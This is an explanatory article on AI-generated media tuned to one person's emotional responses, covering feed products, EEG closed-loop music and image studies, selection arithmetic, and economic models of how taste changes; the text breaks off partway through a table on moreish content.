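# Generative media optimized for individual emotional response and the shaping of preferences

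## What it means to generate media for one person's emotions

Response-optimized media are songs, pictures, videos or games that a system selects or generates to raise a measured response in one particular person. Recommender systems, which rank existing items for a user by predicting that user's response to them, date from the 1990s and now order most of what people see on shopping sites, video apps and music services. Models that can turn a short description into a finished song or a watchable clip reached the general public only in the 2020s. A system that combined the two could make something for one person, then adjust it until it produces the intended response. People disagree about how that would affect the person's tastes, and no long-term trial of it appears to exist.

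Suppose Joan is on the train to work, listening to a song that her software composed about a minute ago. She skips it after twenty seconds, so the next song has no singer. She lets that one play and replays the passage where the strings come in, so the strings come in sooner in the following song. After a month, Joan has heard several hundred songs that nobody else has heard, and her reaction to each one shaped the next. In a closed loop like this, the system measures a person's response and uses it to choose or make the next item. Some laboratory versions measure the response from brain signals, but skips and replays are enough to raise the problem of preference shaping.

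### Choosing from a catalogue and making something new

A conventional music service would instead choose recordings for Joan from those that already exist, which is how Spotify built its business. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form of this task as a function f(u, i), which estimates how well item i suits user u. The system computes f for each item in a candidate set and shows the user the handful with the highest scores. However good the estimate, Joan can only hear what is in the set. If nobody has recorded slow string music over the drum pattern she loves, the system can't recommend it.

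With generation, the limit is what the model can produce, which is looser and allows a much closer fit. A recommender that detects Joan's preference for strings that enter early has to find another recording with that feature, and that recording will differ from the last in many other ways. A generator can keep the tempo and key and bring the strings in four bars earlier. It can also keep making similar music for as long as she listens, whereas a listener who exhausts one part of a catalogue has to move to another. Other people also made the works in a catalogue for their own reasons, so even a narrow recommendation exposes Joan to a few creative decisions that her own behavior didn't prompt.

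In practice, the distinction between selecting media and generating it is not sharp. Hou and colleagues apply the term "generative recommendation" to any recommender that uses a generative model, including systems in which the model only fills gaps in the training data or ranks items that already exist. Producing new content for the user is one branch of the field. A company can also generate a million clips first and rank them afterwards, in which case it still uses f and only the candidate set has changed. A generator that makes music for Joan also starts from a model trained on many other people's music, which her skips then adjust slightly.

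### The feeling and its measurement

Joan's affective response is what she feels when the strings arrive, including pleasure, arousal and bodily signs such as chills. In the notation of Hou and colleagues, each training example for a conventional recommender contains a user, an item and an observed interaction, recorded as a rating, or as a one or zero for whether the user did something. That number is a proxy signal, a measurement the system optimizes in place of the feeling, which does not appear in the mathematics. Joan may have replayed the passage because it gave her chills, or because the train went through a tunnel.

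Large companies work almost entirely with proxies of this kind. In July 2026, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors that a change to the ranking of Instagram's short videos had raised reshares and time spent. She called these "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching", according to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Perhaps they usually are. But Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took up TikTok to study it while his company was building a video app. He described getting "addicted", spent three hours on the app one Saturday, and deleted it, according to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026). Judged by time spent, that Saturday would count as a good match between content and user, even though he deleted the app.

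One executive's weekend proves little, but it shows why we need to distinguish liking from wanting, which people conflate in ordinary speech. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives while it lasts. Wanting is the motivation to seek or repeat an experience, and it can persist when liking falls. Clicks, plays and minutes, which the industry calls engagement, seem to measure wanting better than liking, because they record what a person did next, not how it felt. A system that raises engagement may be raising both wanting and liking, but nobody can tell from the engagement figures alone.

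### Why "serve or reshape?" is an ambiguous question

Taste here means a person's lasting disposition to enjoy some kinds of media more than others. A single choice can be weak evidence of taste because it also depends on the person's mood. Joan, short of sleep on a crowded train, might skip a song she would have loved on Sunday. If a system concludes from the skip that she dislikes that kind of song and stops making songs like it, she has little chance to correct the mistake.

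Suppose, though, that the system judges her responses accurately. In January she enjoys string music and jazz about equally. She skips the string pieces slightly less often, so the system makes more of them, and she enjoys nearly every song. In June she plays a jazz record she used to love and finds that it bores her. The system changed her preferences by serving them, one song at a time. Someone who says people are getting what they like and someone who says the machine is shaping what people like may therefore agree on all the facts.

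People could still disagree about the facts. Joan may have heard nothing but strings since March and would happily pick jazz if anyone offered it, in which case only her exposure has changed. A preference shift is a change in what a person would choose or value, so the test is to give her the same options in June that she had in January. Even a real shift might have nothing to do with the system, because people can tire of jazz on their own. To blame or credit the loop, one has to know what Joan would have come to like with an ordinary music service or a shelf of records. If the loop did cause the shift, whether that was bad is a separate question, since a good piano teacher also changes what a pupil enjoys.

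There are three main views of what such media would do. The first is that they serve the tastes people already have, so a closer fit just means more enjoyment and less time wasted on songs they don't like. The second is that they steer people toward tastes that are easy to satisfy, because the system scores better when listeners are predictable. The third is that they stop tastes from developing, because a system that always predicts correctly what a listener will like never plays her the odd, half-disliked songs that might have led to a new taste. All three can be true, of different listeners or of the same listener in different years.

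### What exists in late 2026

Large consumer products have so far been less intimate than Joan's software. The closest have been feeds of AI-generated video, and the two best known appeared in the autumn of 2025.

Users of Vibes, Meta's AI feed, make clips from text prompts and creative tools, and other users scroll past them, share them or remix them. *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* (Dorn, 2025) describes opening the feed that October and seeing a breakdancing mouse in a blue suit, which had 1,000 likes, followed by a tidal wave, a waving cat, and Jesus handing out fish. Meta began testing Vibes as a separate app in early 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). In the company's first report to investors after the launch, management called retention good and said media creation inside the Meta AI app had risen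 more than tenfold, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. These measures cover whether people came back and how much they made, but not how much they enjoyed the clips.

OpenAI announced its own app, Sora, on September 30, 2025, in *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Sora is the more informative case because OpenAI published the feed's rules. *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) describes a feed meant to favor "creativity and active participation, not passive scrolling", rank posts from people the user knows above posts from strangers, and let users tell the ranking system what they are in the mood for. Parents could switch off personalization for their teenagers. The ranking could use a user's posts, follows, likes, comments and remixes, rough location, and, unless the user objected, ChatGPT history. The stated aim was to predict whether a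 clip was something the user would like to see and "riff off of", which shows that a company can at least state a target other than watch time. But the signals also included views and likes, and OpenAI gave no weights, so an outsider could not tell how much the stated aim mattered when it conflicted with the view count.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, its feed of generated video, and shut it down on April 26. Tech Brew's *OpenAI gives up on Hollywood dreams* describes the closure, which also ended a planned $1 billion investment by Disney, as the first in a cull of "side quests" in favor of coding and business products. 腾讯科技's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, gives two reasons for the closure: downloads kept falling after the app had reached the top of Apple's App Store, and the computing bill was enormous. This is not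 clear evidence that the public rejected generated media. The falling downloads suggest that the novelty wore off, but the cost of making video would have hurt a popular app too, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each reason mattered.

Sora may return in another form. In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported talks to hand the model to a startup whose founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora. According to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, the startup would adapt the model and sell it to filmmakers as a professional tool, but the two sides had not settled whether it would receive the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model produces. The reported plan does not include bringing back the feed.

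Meta is heading the other way. *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, predicted a "major AI acceleration" that year, alongside up to $135 billion of capital spending. In July, Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* presented two new generators, the first of which can draw on Instagram for social context. On that month's investor call, Zuckerberg said users already see posts from people they follow and from creators they don't, and he promised to add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content". That phrase could describe Joan's software or an ordinary feed with many more clips, and Zuckerberg did not say which he meant.

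Meta has also moved beyond video with Pocket, an app that lets people describe a small game, has AI build it, and puts the result in a social feed (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*). It was live across the United States by August (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US*). In music, Suno makes a finished song from a typed description. This is closer to Joan's case in one respect, since the person who requests the song is often the one who listens to it. But a typed request is a deliberate instruction. Joan never gave one, and her software worked from reactions she may not have noticed.

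Vibes, Sora and Pocket share a two-step design. Someone makes an item with AI and posts it for anyone to see, and a recommender then ranks the posted items separately for each viewer. Most of the AI-generated media that people see in feeds today reaches them this way, so only the selection is personalized. Research on recommender systems therefore applies fairly directly to products like these, but only by analogy to a system that generates media for one particular viewer.

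Feeds have a lot of AI-generated video to rank. Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, looked at the first 500 videos TikTok showed to a new account and classed 294 of them, or 59 percent, as "AI slop". *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this was roughly three times the share Kapwing found on YouTube. Kapwing also examined 10,742 TikTok videos across 20 categories and found the highest share, 57 percent, in children's content. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, however, and its definition mixes origin with quality. It covers both obviously AI-made visuals and low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voices, but misses any AI video good enough to pass as human-made. The 59 percent figure also comes from a single account, and it describes what TikTok shows *before* it has learned anything about the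 viewer. Someone with a year of viewing history might see far less of this material, or far more.

Several platforms have started to limit AI-generated content. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, reports that Pinterest lets users reduce the AI content in their feeds, YouTube has limited what people can earn from AI copies of other creators' work, and TikTok has expanded its labeling. Snapchat went further and said it would no longer recommend wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of short clips. Hutchinson concludes that the platforms overestimated their audiences' enthusiasm for AI. That may be true of clips made for a general audience, but the platforms have not yet tested whether people would tire as quickly of clips made for them alone.

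## How media are fitted to one person's response

Joan's software goes through the same five steps for every song. It records a signal, such as the skip at twenty seconds. It then uses all the signals so far to fit a model of Joan, which is a formula that predicts her response to a song from a description of it. Next it picks or composes a song with a high prediction, plays it, and measures what she does. It refits the formula with the new measurement and uses the revised version to pick or compose the next song.

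That last step closes the feedback loop. Someone could instead record Joan's responses once, make her a hundred songs from the resulting formula, and never check how she responded to them. The songs would still be response-optimized, but any mistake in the formula would go uncorrected. Some of the best-known laboratory systems work this way.

### What each signal can show

The right signal depends on what the designer wants to increase. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) distinguishes emotions, which are brief, intense responses to a particular stimulus, from moods, which are diffuse and last longer, and attitudes, which are stable. Joan's taste for strings is an attitude, her chill when they enter is an emotion, and her gloom on the train is a mood that affects both. Clicks and listening histories suit attitudes well enough because a system can average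 over hundreds of them, but that average doesn't show whether the strings moved Joan at a particular moment.

Behavior is by far the easiest signal to collect, because it arrives all the time and Joan doesn't have to do anything special to supply it. But it tracks wanting better than liking, and she does nothing for most of any song.

Ratings are the most direct measure of feeling because people report what they felt. They can also separate pleasure from excitement, or enjoyment from the wish to hear more, if people rate each one. Rating a song while it plays interrupts the listening. Joan can score it afterward, but that gives one number for three minutes of music, and she may base it partly on what she thinks a person of good taste should like.

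A camera can record a smile as it happens. According to the psychology that Hasan and Bunescu draw on, emotions often come with characteristic facial expressions that moods and attitudes may lack. But many people enjoy music without any visible expression, and a listener who does smile may be reacting to a message from her sister rather than to the music.

Skin conductance (which rises with sweating), heart rate and pupil size track arousal, and all three tend to rise during musical chills. They also rise when a car nearly hits you, so they are poor evidence that the arousal is pleasant. Even within music, these bodily signs and reported feelings don't always change together. *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* (Kondoh, Etani and colleagues, 2025) describes two drug experiments. In one, people reported more chills and pleasure after a drug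 that mimics dopamine than after a drug that blocks it, but their skin conductance did not differ significantly. In the other, an opioid drug raised skin conductance but did not change reported chills. Software could therefore optimize Joan's skin conductance without giving her more pleasure.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp or in the ears, and it detects changes very quickly. In *Tracking cortical representations of facial attractiveness using time-resolved representational similarity analysis*, Kaiser and Nyga (2020) showed people 100 photographs of faces and found activity related to each person's own judgments of attractiveness 150 to 200 milliseconds after a face appeared. But EEG doesn't measure pleasure directly. Someone has to find a pattern that accompanies pleasure, and that pattern may not hold a week later.

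Fitting music to a person's emotions can go badly wrong if the signal used doesn't track those emotions. *A closed-loop, music-based brain-computer interface for emotion mediation* (Ehrlich, Agres and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system that turned EEG into continuously generated music. Preliminary results from five users suggested that people could change the music by recalling emotional memories. *A Minimalist Brain–Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification* (Monroy-D'Croz, Ramirez-Melendez and Cespedes-Guevara, 2026) describes an adaptation of that music generator to a simpler signal, the difference in a particular brain rhythm between the left and right sides of the forehead. The researchers asked 22 people to make themselves happy in eight trials and sad in another eight, with 30 seconds of music each time. The signal did not reliably distinguish the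 happy trials from the sad ones, and the experimental conditions accounted for 0.40 percent of its variance. Nobody separately measured what the participants felt, but they may well have felt the intended emotions, in which case the music was following something else.

### The Chill Brain-Music Interface

Kondoh and colleagues built the Chill Brain-Music Interface, a working loop that uses an EEG decoder, and tested it against several alternatives. The system selects existing songs rather than generating new ones, so the test provides evidence about fitting music to a person and only indirectly about generated media.

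Twenty-four people each supplied three songs that had given them chills. In the laboratory they heard 90 seconds of each of these songs and of three supplied by another participant, through earphones that also served as EEG electrodes. They pressed a key whenever they felt a chill and rated their pleasure from 0 to 100 after each song. Their own songs gave them 20.7 chills on average and a pleasure rating of 86, compared with 6.7 chills and a rating of 57 for the other participant's songs.

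The researchers then fitted two models for each listener. An acoustic model, trained on only six rated songs, predicted the pleasure rating from a song's sound. An EEG decoder estimated from four-second stretches of brain activity whether the person was hearing one of their own songs or one of the other person's. It was right 73.6 percent of the time on stretches not used in training, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

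I would be wrong to call this 73.6 percent accuracy at detecting pleasure.

The decoder's accuracy measures how well it told a person's own songs apart from someone else's. People know their own songs better as well as liking them more, so the decoder may partly have been detecting recognition. The held-back stretches also came from the same six songs as the training data, and neighboring stretches overlapped by half, so accuracy could be lower on different songs, which the decoder had to handle next.

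The software chose from 7,225 songs on the Japanese charts of 2018 to 2022. For each listener, it ranked the songs by predicted pleasure and by acoustic similarity to the listener's own three songs. It then made four playlists of seven songs, two from the top of the ranking to raise pleasure and two from the bottom to lower it. Each playlist opened with a song from the middle of the ranking as a baseline. For one playlist in each pair, the decoder estimated the listener's pleasure during every song. The software added each estimate to the acoustic model as if it were a new rating, then reranked the songs. The ranking stayed fixed for the other playlist.

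The researchers dropped four people from the analysis. Two had not responded clearly enough more to their own songs, one had a decoder that stuck at high values, and one had noisy recordings. The remaining 20 gave these results:

| Playlist | Where the songs came from | Mean chills | Mean pleasure (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure-raising, with EEG updates | Top 72, reranked after each song | 10.50 | 69.47 |
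| Pleasure-raising, acoustic model only | Top 432, fixed ranking | 9.50 | 60.05 |
| Pleasure-lowering, acoustic model only | Bottom 432, fixed ranking | 6.25 | 51.06 |
| Pleasure-lowering, with EEG updates | Bottom 72, reranked after each song | 4.90 | 49.17 |

The EEG-updated pleasure-raising playlist produced significantly more chills than its pleasure-lowering counterpart, and significantly more pleasure than either pleasure-lowering playlist. This is a fairly easy test, because the playlists were designed to have opposite effects. A better test of what the EEG adds is to compare the two pleasure-raising playlists, and the EEG-updated one did not produce significantly more chills (p = 0.242) or pleasure (p = 0.443) than the acoustic one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in pleasure ran from about −4 to 22 points, so the EEG may add a lot or nothing. Even a significant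 difference would have been hard to attribute to the EEG, because the EEG version drew on the top 1 percent of songs and the acoustic version on the top 6 percent, and the stricter selection alone might have produced the difference.

Kondoh and colleagues are more optimistic. They point out that the EEG-updated playlist beat the pleasure-lowering ones on more measures than the acoustic playlist did. But one playlist can reach significance and another narrowly miss it when the two hardly differ. Among the 17 people with enough clean data, the pleasure decoded from EEG was also higher with the EEG-updated playlist than with the acoustic one. However, the loop used that decoded value to choose songs, so this result shows that the loop raised its proxy signal. The listeners' own ratings don't clearly show that their pleasure rose too.

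Monroy-D'Croz and colleagues recommend a better control, in which some people hear music driven by another person's EEG. If Joan enjoyed a playlist driven by a stranger's EEG as much as one driven by her own, her brain signal would be adding nothing. The results also call for caution because all the researchers work for VIE, which makes the earphones. The four playlists took about 40 minutes to hear, so the experiment can't show whether a tenth session would please anyone as much as the first.

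### Systems that generate the item

A team in Helsinki and Copenhagen used EEG to steer a face generator rather than only to select existing media. The generator turns a list of numbers into a portrait, and similar lists give similar portraits. If the EEG reveals which portraits a person responded to, software can look for a new list that combines those portraits' features. In *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories*, Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2020) did this with participants who concentrated on a category such as old or young faces. The University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder* describes a later experiment in which 30 volunteers concentrated on the faces they found attractive.

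The researchers then made new portraits for each volunteer and tested them double-blind against matched controls. The portraits matched the volunteers' preferences with over 80 percent accuracy. A secondary account, 4KSoft's *Researchers Taught an Artificial Neural Network…* (2021), adds that the test took place two months after the recording. Volunteers found 86.7 percent of the faces designed to attract them attractive, against 20 percent of those designed to be unattractive. The delay makes it less likely that the system had merely captured a passing mood. However, volunteers may have judged a face attractive without enjoying the sight of it, and their judgments were never fed back into the generator.

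The EEG's contribution is also unclear. The neurologist Steven Novella argued in *Reading Attraction in the Brain* (2021) that the system only detected whether a reaction was positive or negative, which volunteers could have shown by swiping left or right. The researchers hoped that brain responses would escape the social pressure that distorts deliberate answers, but they did not compare the two methods. *Brain Supervised Image Editing* (Davis, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2022) made such a comparison for features like "old" and "smiling", and found that EEG worked about as well as manual labels. But people mostly agree on who is smiling, so the result might differ for attractiveness.

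*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) connects an image generator to a simple statistical model that learns, from the images shown so far, how a person's score depends on the features of an image. The model estimates which change in those features would raise the score, and the generator draws new images in that direction. The score can come from EEG, but when ten participants used the system to make happier images, it came from their own ratings. Those rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten rounds, on a scale from 0 (sad, unpleasant) to 1 (happy, pleasant). This is the most direct test of pleasant feeling in any of these generators, but it was short, and the reported result includes no comparison with, for example, ten rounds of ordinary cheerful pictures. Li and colleagues also warn that quite different images can evoke similar EEG responses, so a version that relied on EEG might raise the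 score with an image the person didn't like.

The evidence for generated music is thinner. Neupane, Maharjan and colleagues, in *Brainwave Entrainment via Generative Audio Models*, tried to make MusicGen, a model that generates music from text, produce more relaxing output. They recorded 49 people listening to 43 tracks and measured alpha power, the strength of a brain rhythm that accompanies relaxed wakefulness. Each session's reward was the proportional change from a baseline without music:

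r = (alpha during music − alpha at baseline) / alpha at baseline

They trained one reward model on all the listeners' data to predict this number from short clips, then adjusted MusicGen until its output scored well. The system therefore fitted music to people in general rather than to any one listener.

During training, the predicted reward rose from about −3 to 9. When people listened to the output, their alpha power fell below baseline with both the adjusted MusicGen and the original. It fell somewhat less with the adjusted version, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.381). The researchers tested only this immediate change, not pleasure. Alpha power would be a doubtful measure of pleasure, since a person can be relaxed and bored.

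Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MindMelody*, come closest to Joan's software, although they intend their system for emotional support. It estimates from EEG how pleasant and how aroused the listener's state is. A language model turns the estimate into a plan for tempo, texture and loudness, and an adapted MusicGen produces a ten-second clip. The system then takes another EEG reading. If e is the listener's estimated state after the clip and e* is the desired state, the next clip aims for

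e + α(e* − e)

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, each clip aims to cover half the remaining distance.

In a short pilot study, listeners compared this system with a human-selected playlist, music generated from text alone, and music generated from text plus a fixed estimate of emotion, without knowing which was which. On five-point scales, the full system scored 4.18 for helpfulness, against 4.01 for the playlist, and 4.21 against 4.06 for how well the music matched the emotion. The playlist scored higher for naturalness, at 4.34 against the full system's 4.12. These gaps are small, and the paper does not state how many people took part. Listeners did not rate pleasure, which is different from emotional match, since a sad song can match a sad mood and still be one the listener would rather not hear. The full system produced the largest improvement in pleasantness, but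 that figure came from EEG, the same kind of signal that steered the music.

### How much a bigger search gains

A generator can produce far more candidates than anyone could listen to, so the value of the extra candidates depends on how well the software can rank them. Let P be Joan's predicted enjoyment of a song and T her true enjoyment, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Suppose they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, which makes P a useful but mediocre predictor. Then

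T = 0.5P + e

where e is the part of her enjoyment that the prediction misses, and it averages zero whatever the value of P.

If the software makes 100 songs and plays the one with the highest P, that song's P will average about 2.51, and its true enjoyment will average half of that, about 1.25 standard deviations above a song picked at random. With 10,000 candidates, the highest P averages about 3.85, and the gain in true enjoyment is about 1.93. Even a mediocre predictor can therefore raise enjoyment substantially. But using a hundred times as many candidates added only 0.67 standard deviations, and the software could have gained as much from the original 100 by raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.77. A catalogue of 7,225 songs, like the one in the Chill Brain-Music Interface, would already give about 1.9. On these assumptions, a generator gains little over a large catalogue by making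 more songs. To do much better, it would have to make songs that suit Joan better on average, or produce data that improve the predictions.

The arithmetic assumes that the relationship between P and T holds even when P is very high, but it may not hold for extreme generated songs. Suppose the model has learned that Joan replays passages where the strings enter loudly. In recorded music, composers usually put a quiet build-up before a loud entry, but a generator optimized to raise P could bring the strings in loudly every eight seconds. The song would be unbearable despite its very high P. For such songs, e no longer averages zero, because the search selects songs that the formula overrates. Something similar may have happened when Neupane and colleagues trained MusicGen, since the predicted reward rose sharply but the listeners' brains showed no clear benefit, although the validation sample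 was small.

The assumption can also fail if the predictor is occasionally wrong by a huge margin. The top-scoring song out of 10,000 is then more likely to be one the predictor badly overrated than an exceptionally good one, and a bigger search can make the result worse. Variations on one string piece also aren't independent of each other, so the best of 10,000 will stand out less than the calculation implies.

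A closed loop corrects some of this. Joan skips the unbearable song, and the software lowers its predictions for others like it. But if she keeps replaying a song she no longer enjoys, each replay strengthens the prediction that she likes it. How well the predictions correlate with her enjoyment depends on how well they correlate with the signal, here her replays, and how well the signal correlates with her enjoyment. If the errors are independent, the two correlations multiply, so 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.48. More data can push the 0.8 toward 1, but as long as replays correlate with Joan's enjoyment at 0.6, the software can't do better than 0.6.

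## The view that optimized media serve the tastes people have

Suppose Joan's favorite music is slow strings over fast jungle drums with Welsh vocals, and about 200 other people would enjoy it too. If a recording costs $2,000 to make and each listener brings in $1 a year, it would take ten years to recoup that, so probably nobody will record it. A generator can make the song for much less, so Joan alone is a large enough audience.

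A catalogue serves common tastes best, and people with other tastes have to settle for the closest match. The earlier comparison of a generator with a large catalogue assumed that songs from both suited Joan equally well on average, which isn't true if her taste is rare. If the generator's songs suit her one standard deviation better on average, she gains more than she did from searching a hundred times as many songs.

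The argument also relies on Joan's authority over her own enjoyment. If she says she is enjoying the song now playing, a critic has little evidence that she isn't, even though she may be wrong about why she likes it or about what she will like next year. On this view, anyone who wants to mix in music she likes less has to explain what she would gain from it.

### Stable tastes and accumulated experience

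One worry is that Joan's tastes change, since by June she had stopped liking jazz. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) offers a way to describe such cases without any change of taste. It begins with the economist Alfred Marshall's remark that the more good music people hear, the more they tend to want. Most goods, by contrast, lose some of their appeal as people consume more of them.

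In their account, people don't get satisfaction from a recording directly. They combine it with their own time and skill to produce something they do value, which Stigler and Becker call music appreciation. A person's utility depends on the amount of appreciation, M, and on everything else, Z:

U = U(M, Z)

This function never changes. The amount of appreciation depends on the time spent listening, t, and on the listener's music capital, S:

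M = M(t, S)

More of either raises M, and more capital makes each hour of listening worth more. The capital in period j depends in turn on how much appreciation the person produced in earlier periods, and on education and other skills, E:

S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j)

This accumulated experience is an example of consumption capital.

In the simplest case, M is S times t. If Joan's capital for string music is 1 in January, an hour of listening gives her one unit of appreciation. By June her capital has grown to 2, so a unit takes half an hour. She therefore consumes more appreciation, just as she would buy more apples at half price. She may or may not spend longer listening. If she used to want one unit and now wants three, she listens for an hour and a half, but if she now wants only one and a half, she needs just 45 minutes.

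Listening today also makes later listening more rewarding. A person who looks ahead counts that future benefit, so Stigler and Becker expect young people to devote extra time to music, because they have more years left to enjoy the results. A loop that scores only Joan's reaction to the present song leaves this benefit out. To serve her in Stigler and Becker's sense, it would need to count the results of its choices over a longer time.

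Consumption capital can also decline. Stigler and Becker's example is heroin, where past euphoria makes each later dose less effective. If the person's demand for euphoria isn't very sensitive to its price, heroin use grows while euphoria falls. They argue that a user who accurately foresaw these effects would be worse off if someone prevented the use. But even under a theory this favorable to people's choices, more hours of listening don't show that Joan is getting more out of it.

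An article in Mises Daily, which a free-market institute publishes, objects that Stigler and Becker define changes of taste out of existence by calling them changes in consumption capital. Stigler and Becker partly concede this, writing that nobody can prove their hypothesis directly and that economists should judge it by its usefulness. In the ordinary sense of the word, Joan's taste has changed, whatever an economist calls the cause. A supporter of this section's view can still say that the software helped her get better at enjoying strings, much as a friend with a large record collection might have.

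A rival theory, learning by consuming, holds that people have tastes they don't know about and discover them through experience. *Demand*, a chapter on the economics of culture, discusses both theories and describes Italian survey data in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians listened mainly to popular music. Either theory could explain that pattern. It could also arise because people with broad tastes are more likely to take up an instrument.

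### Music as a way to change a mood

Joan may also want music for its effect on her mood. Many people play one record to calm down and another to get through a run. Generated music would then be a better tool for something people already do, and a listener who sets the goal herself keeps some control over the result.

Music therapists sometimes follow the ISO principle, starting with music that matches a person's mood and moving in steps toward the mood they want. In *How Generative Music Affects the ISO Principle-Based Emotion-Focused Therapy*, Bao, Lyu and colleagues compared AI-generated and human-made piano music in this procedure. Eighteen people each completed six sessions. In every session they watched a film clip meant to make them sad, heard three one-minute pieces, and rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt after each piece. Three sessions used AI music from Udio, Suno and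 Stable Audio, and three used human-made music. For each kind of music, one session ran from sad through neutral to happy, one ran in reverse, and one used a random order.

The first piece gives the cleanest comparison, because everyone had just seen the film. When that piece was happy, average pleasantness rose by 4.0 points with AI music and 2.5 with human-made music. When it was sad, pleasantness rose by 1.0 with AI music and 2.6 with human-made music. Bao and colleagues report both differences as significant. With both kinds of music, the ISO order raised arousal more than the other orders did, but it did not raise pleasantness more.

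The way the researchers chose the pieces may explain much of this. They picked the happy and sad human-made pieces at random from a research collection, but chose the AI pieces that 115 other listeners had ranked as best at conveying each emotion. This would make the happy AI music happier and the sad AI music sadder, which fits both results. The experiment suggests that generated music can lift a low mood for a few minutes, but it doesn't test personalization, because nobody fitted the music to individual listeners.

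Jin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-generated and algorithmically personalized music interventions*, reviewed 21 studies of music that software had generated, selected or adjusted. Only three clearly used a trained generative model, and the median sample was 22 people. Eight studies could separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of hearing music at all, and all eight favored the algorithm. But no study blinded its participants or measured their expectations, so some people may have felt better because they believed a machine was composing for them. Jin rated the certainty of the evidence very low for every outcome and concluded that it does not support clinical use.

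The small study *AI-driven music intervention based on five-tone theory for anxiety* is closer to Joan's case. Its system generated music for 40 anxious students and adjusted it every 30 seconds to their heart and skin signals. The researchers compared the students before and after listening, so the study can't show how much the adjustments contributed. *Development and Evaluation of Individualized Music Therapy for Common Mental Disorders* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger program of four studies on depression, anxiety and insomnia at a Beijing hospital.

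One result in Jin's review complicates the appeal to Joan's authority. Music derived from people's own brain activity reduced their anxiety in a stressful experiment, but music they had chosen themselves did not. Nobody has replicated this. If it holds up, people may know how they want to feel but be poor judges of which song will make them feel that way. That would strengthen the case for a generator but weaken the claim that a system serves people best by following their choices.

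### Telling the system what to do

Joan could also type a request, such as "something with strings, but surprise me." OpenAI's Sora feed accepted such instructions, and Meta has tested a more elaborate version.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe a Meta system that accepts typed requests, speech and taps. Language models turn these into a written profile of what the user does and doesn't want. Another language model then scores each candidate post against the profile. The system removes posts that clash with it and ranks the rest by

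α × (fit with the profile) + (1 − α) × (predicted engagement)

where α sets how much the user's instructions count.

Meta ran a randomized test over several months with adults in the United States and Canada. When the ranking acted on users' feedback, dislikes fell by 2.74 percent and dismissals by 1.70 percent compared with the ordinary feed. Neither fell significantly in a version that added the feedback buttons but left the ranking unchanged, so the improvement seems to have come from acting on the feedback. The test covered only taps on ready-made options, not typed or spoken requests. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that few users give such instructions, and everyone else mostly gets the ordinary ranking.

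People who do give instructions may leave out things that matter to them. Joan might ask for sad songs without saying that she doesn't want one about a dead dog. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this with a guided interview that helped people notice such gaps. They built custom feeds for the social network Bluesky, and participants significantly preferred feeds based on the interview to feeds based on their own written descriptions. So people can often say what they want, but they may need to answer some questions first.

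### Watching more and valuing it less

Since most people give few instructions, systems must infer preferences mainly from behavior. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can go wrong even when a platform's only goal is its users' happiness. Their example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping somebody will take it away.

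Kleinberg and colleagues model a media user as having an impulsive self that reacts only to the current item and a reflective self that looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

While the reflective self still wants to watch, each item is worth v on average. Watching means giving up W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self wants to continue. With probability p, the item hooks the impulsive self, and the person watches the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

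A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the person watches 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self goes on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Adding the phases gives

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and stays away.

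The table gives the net value for two kinds of content when W = 1 and q = 0.8. For the first, v is always 2. For the second, more moreish items are also better, with v = 2 + 0.8p.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net value if v stays at 2 | Net value if v rises with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |

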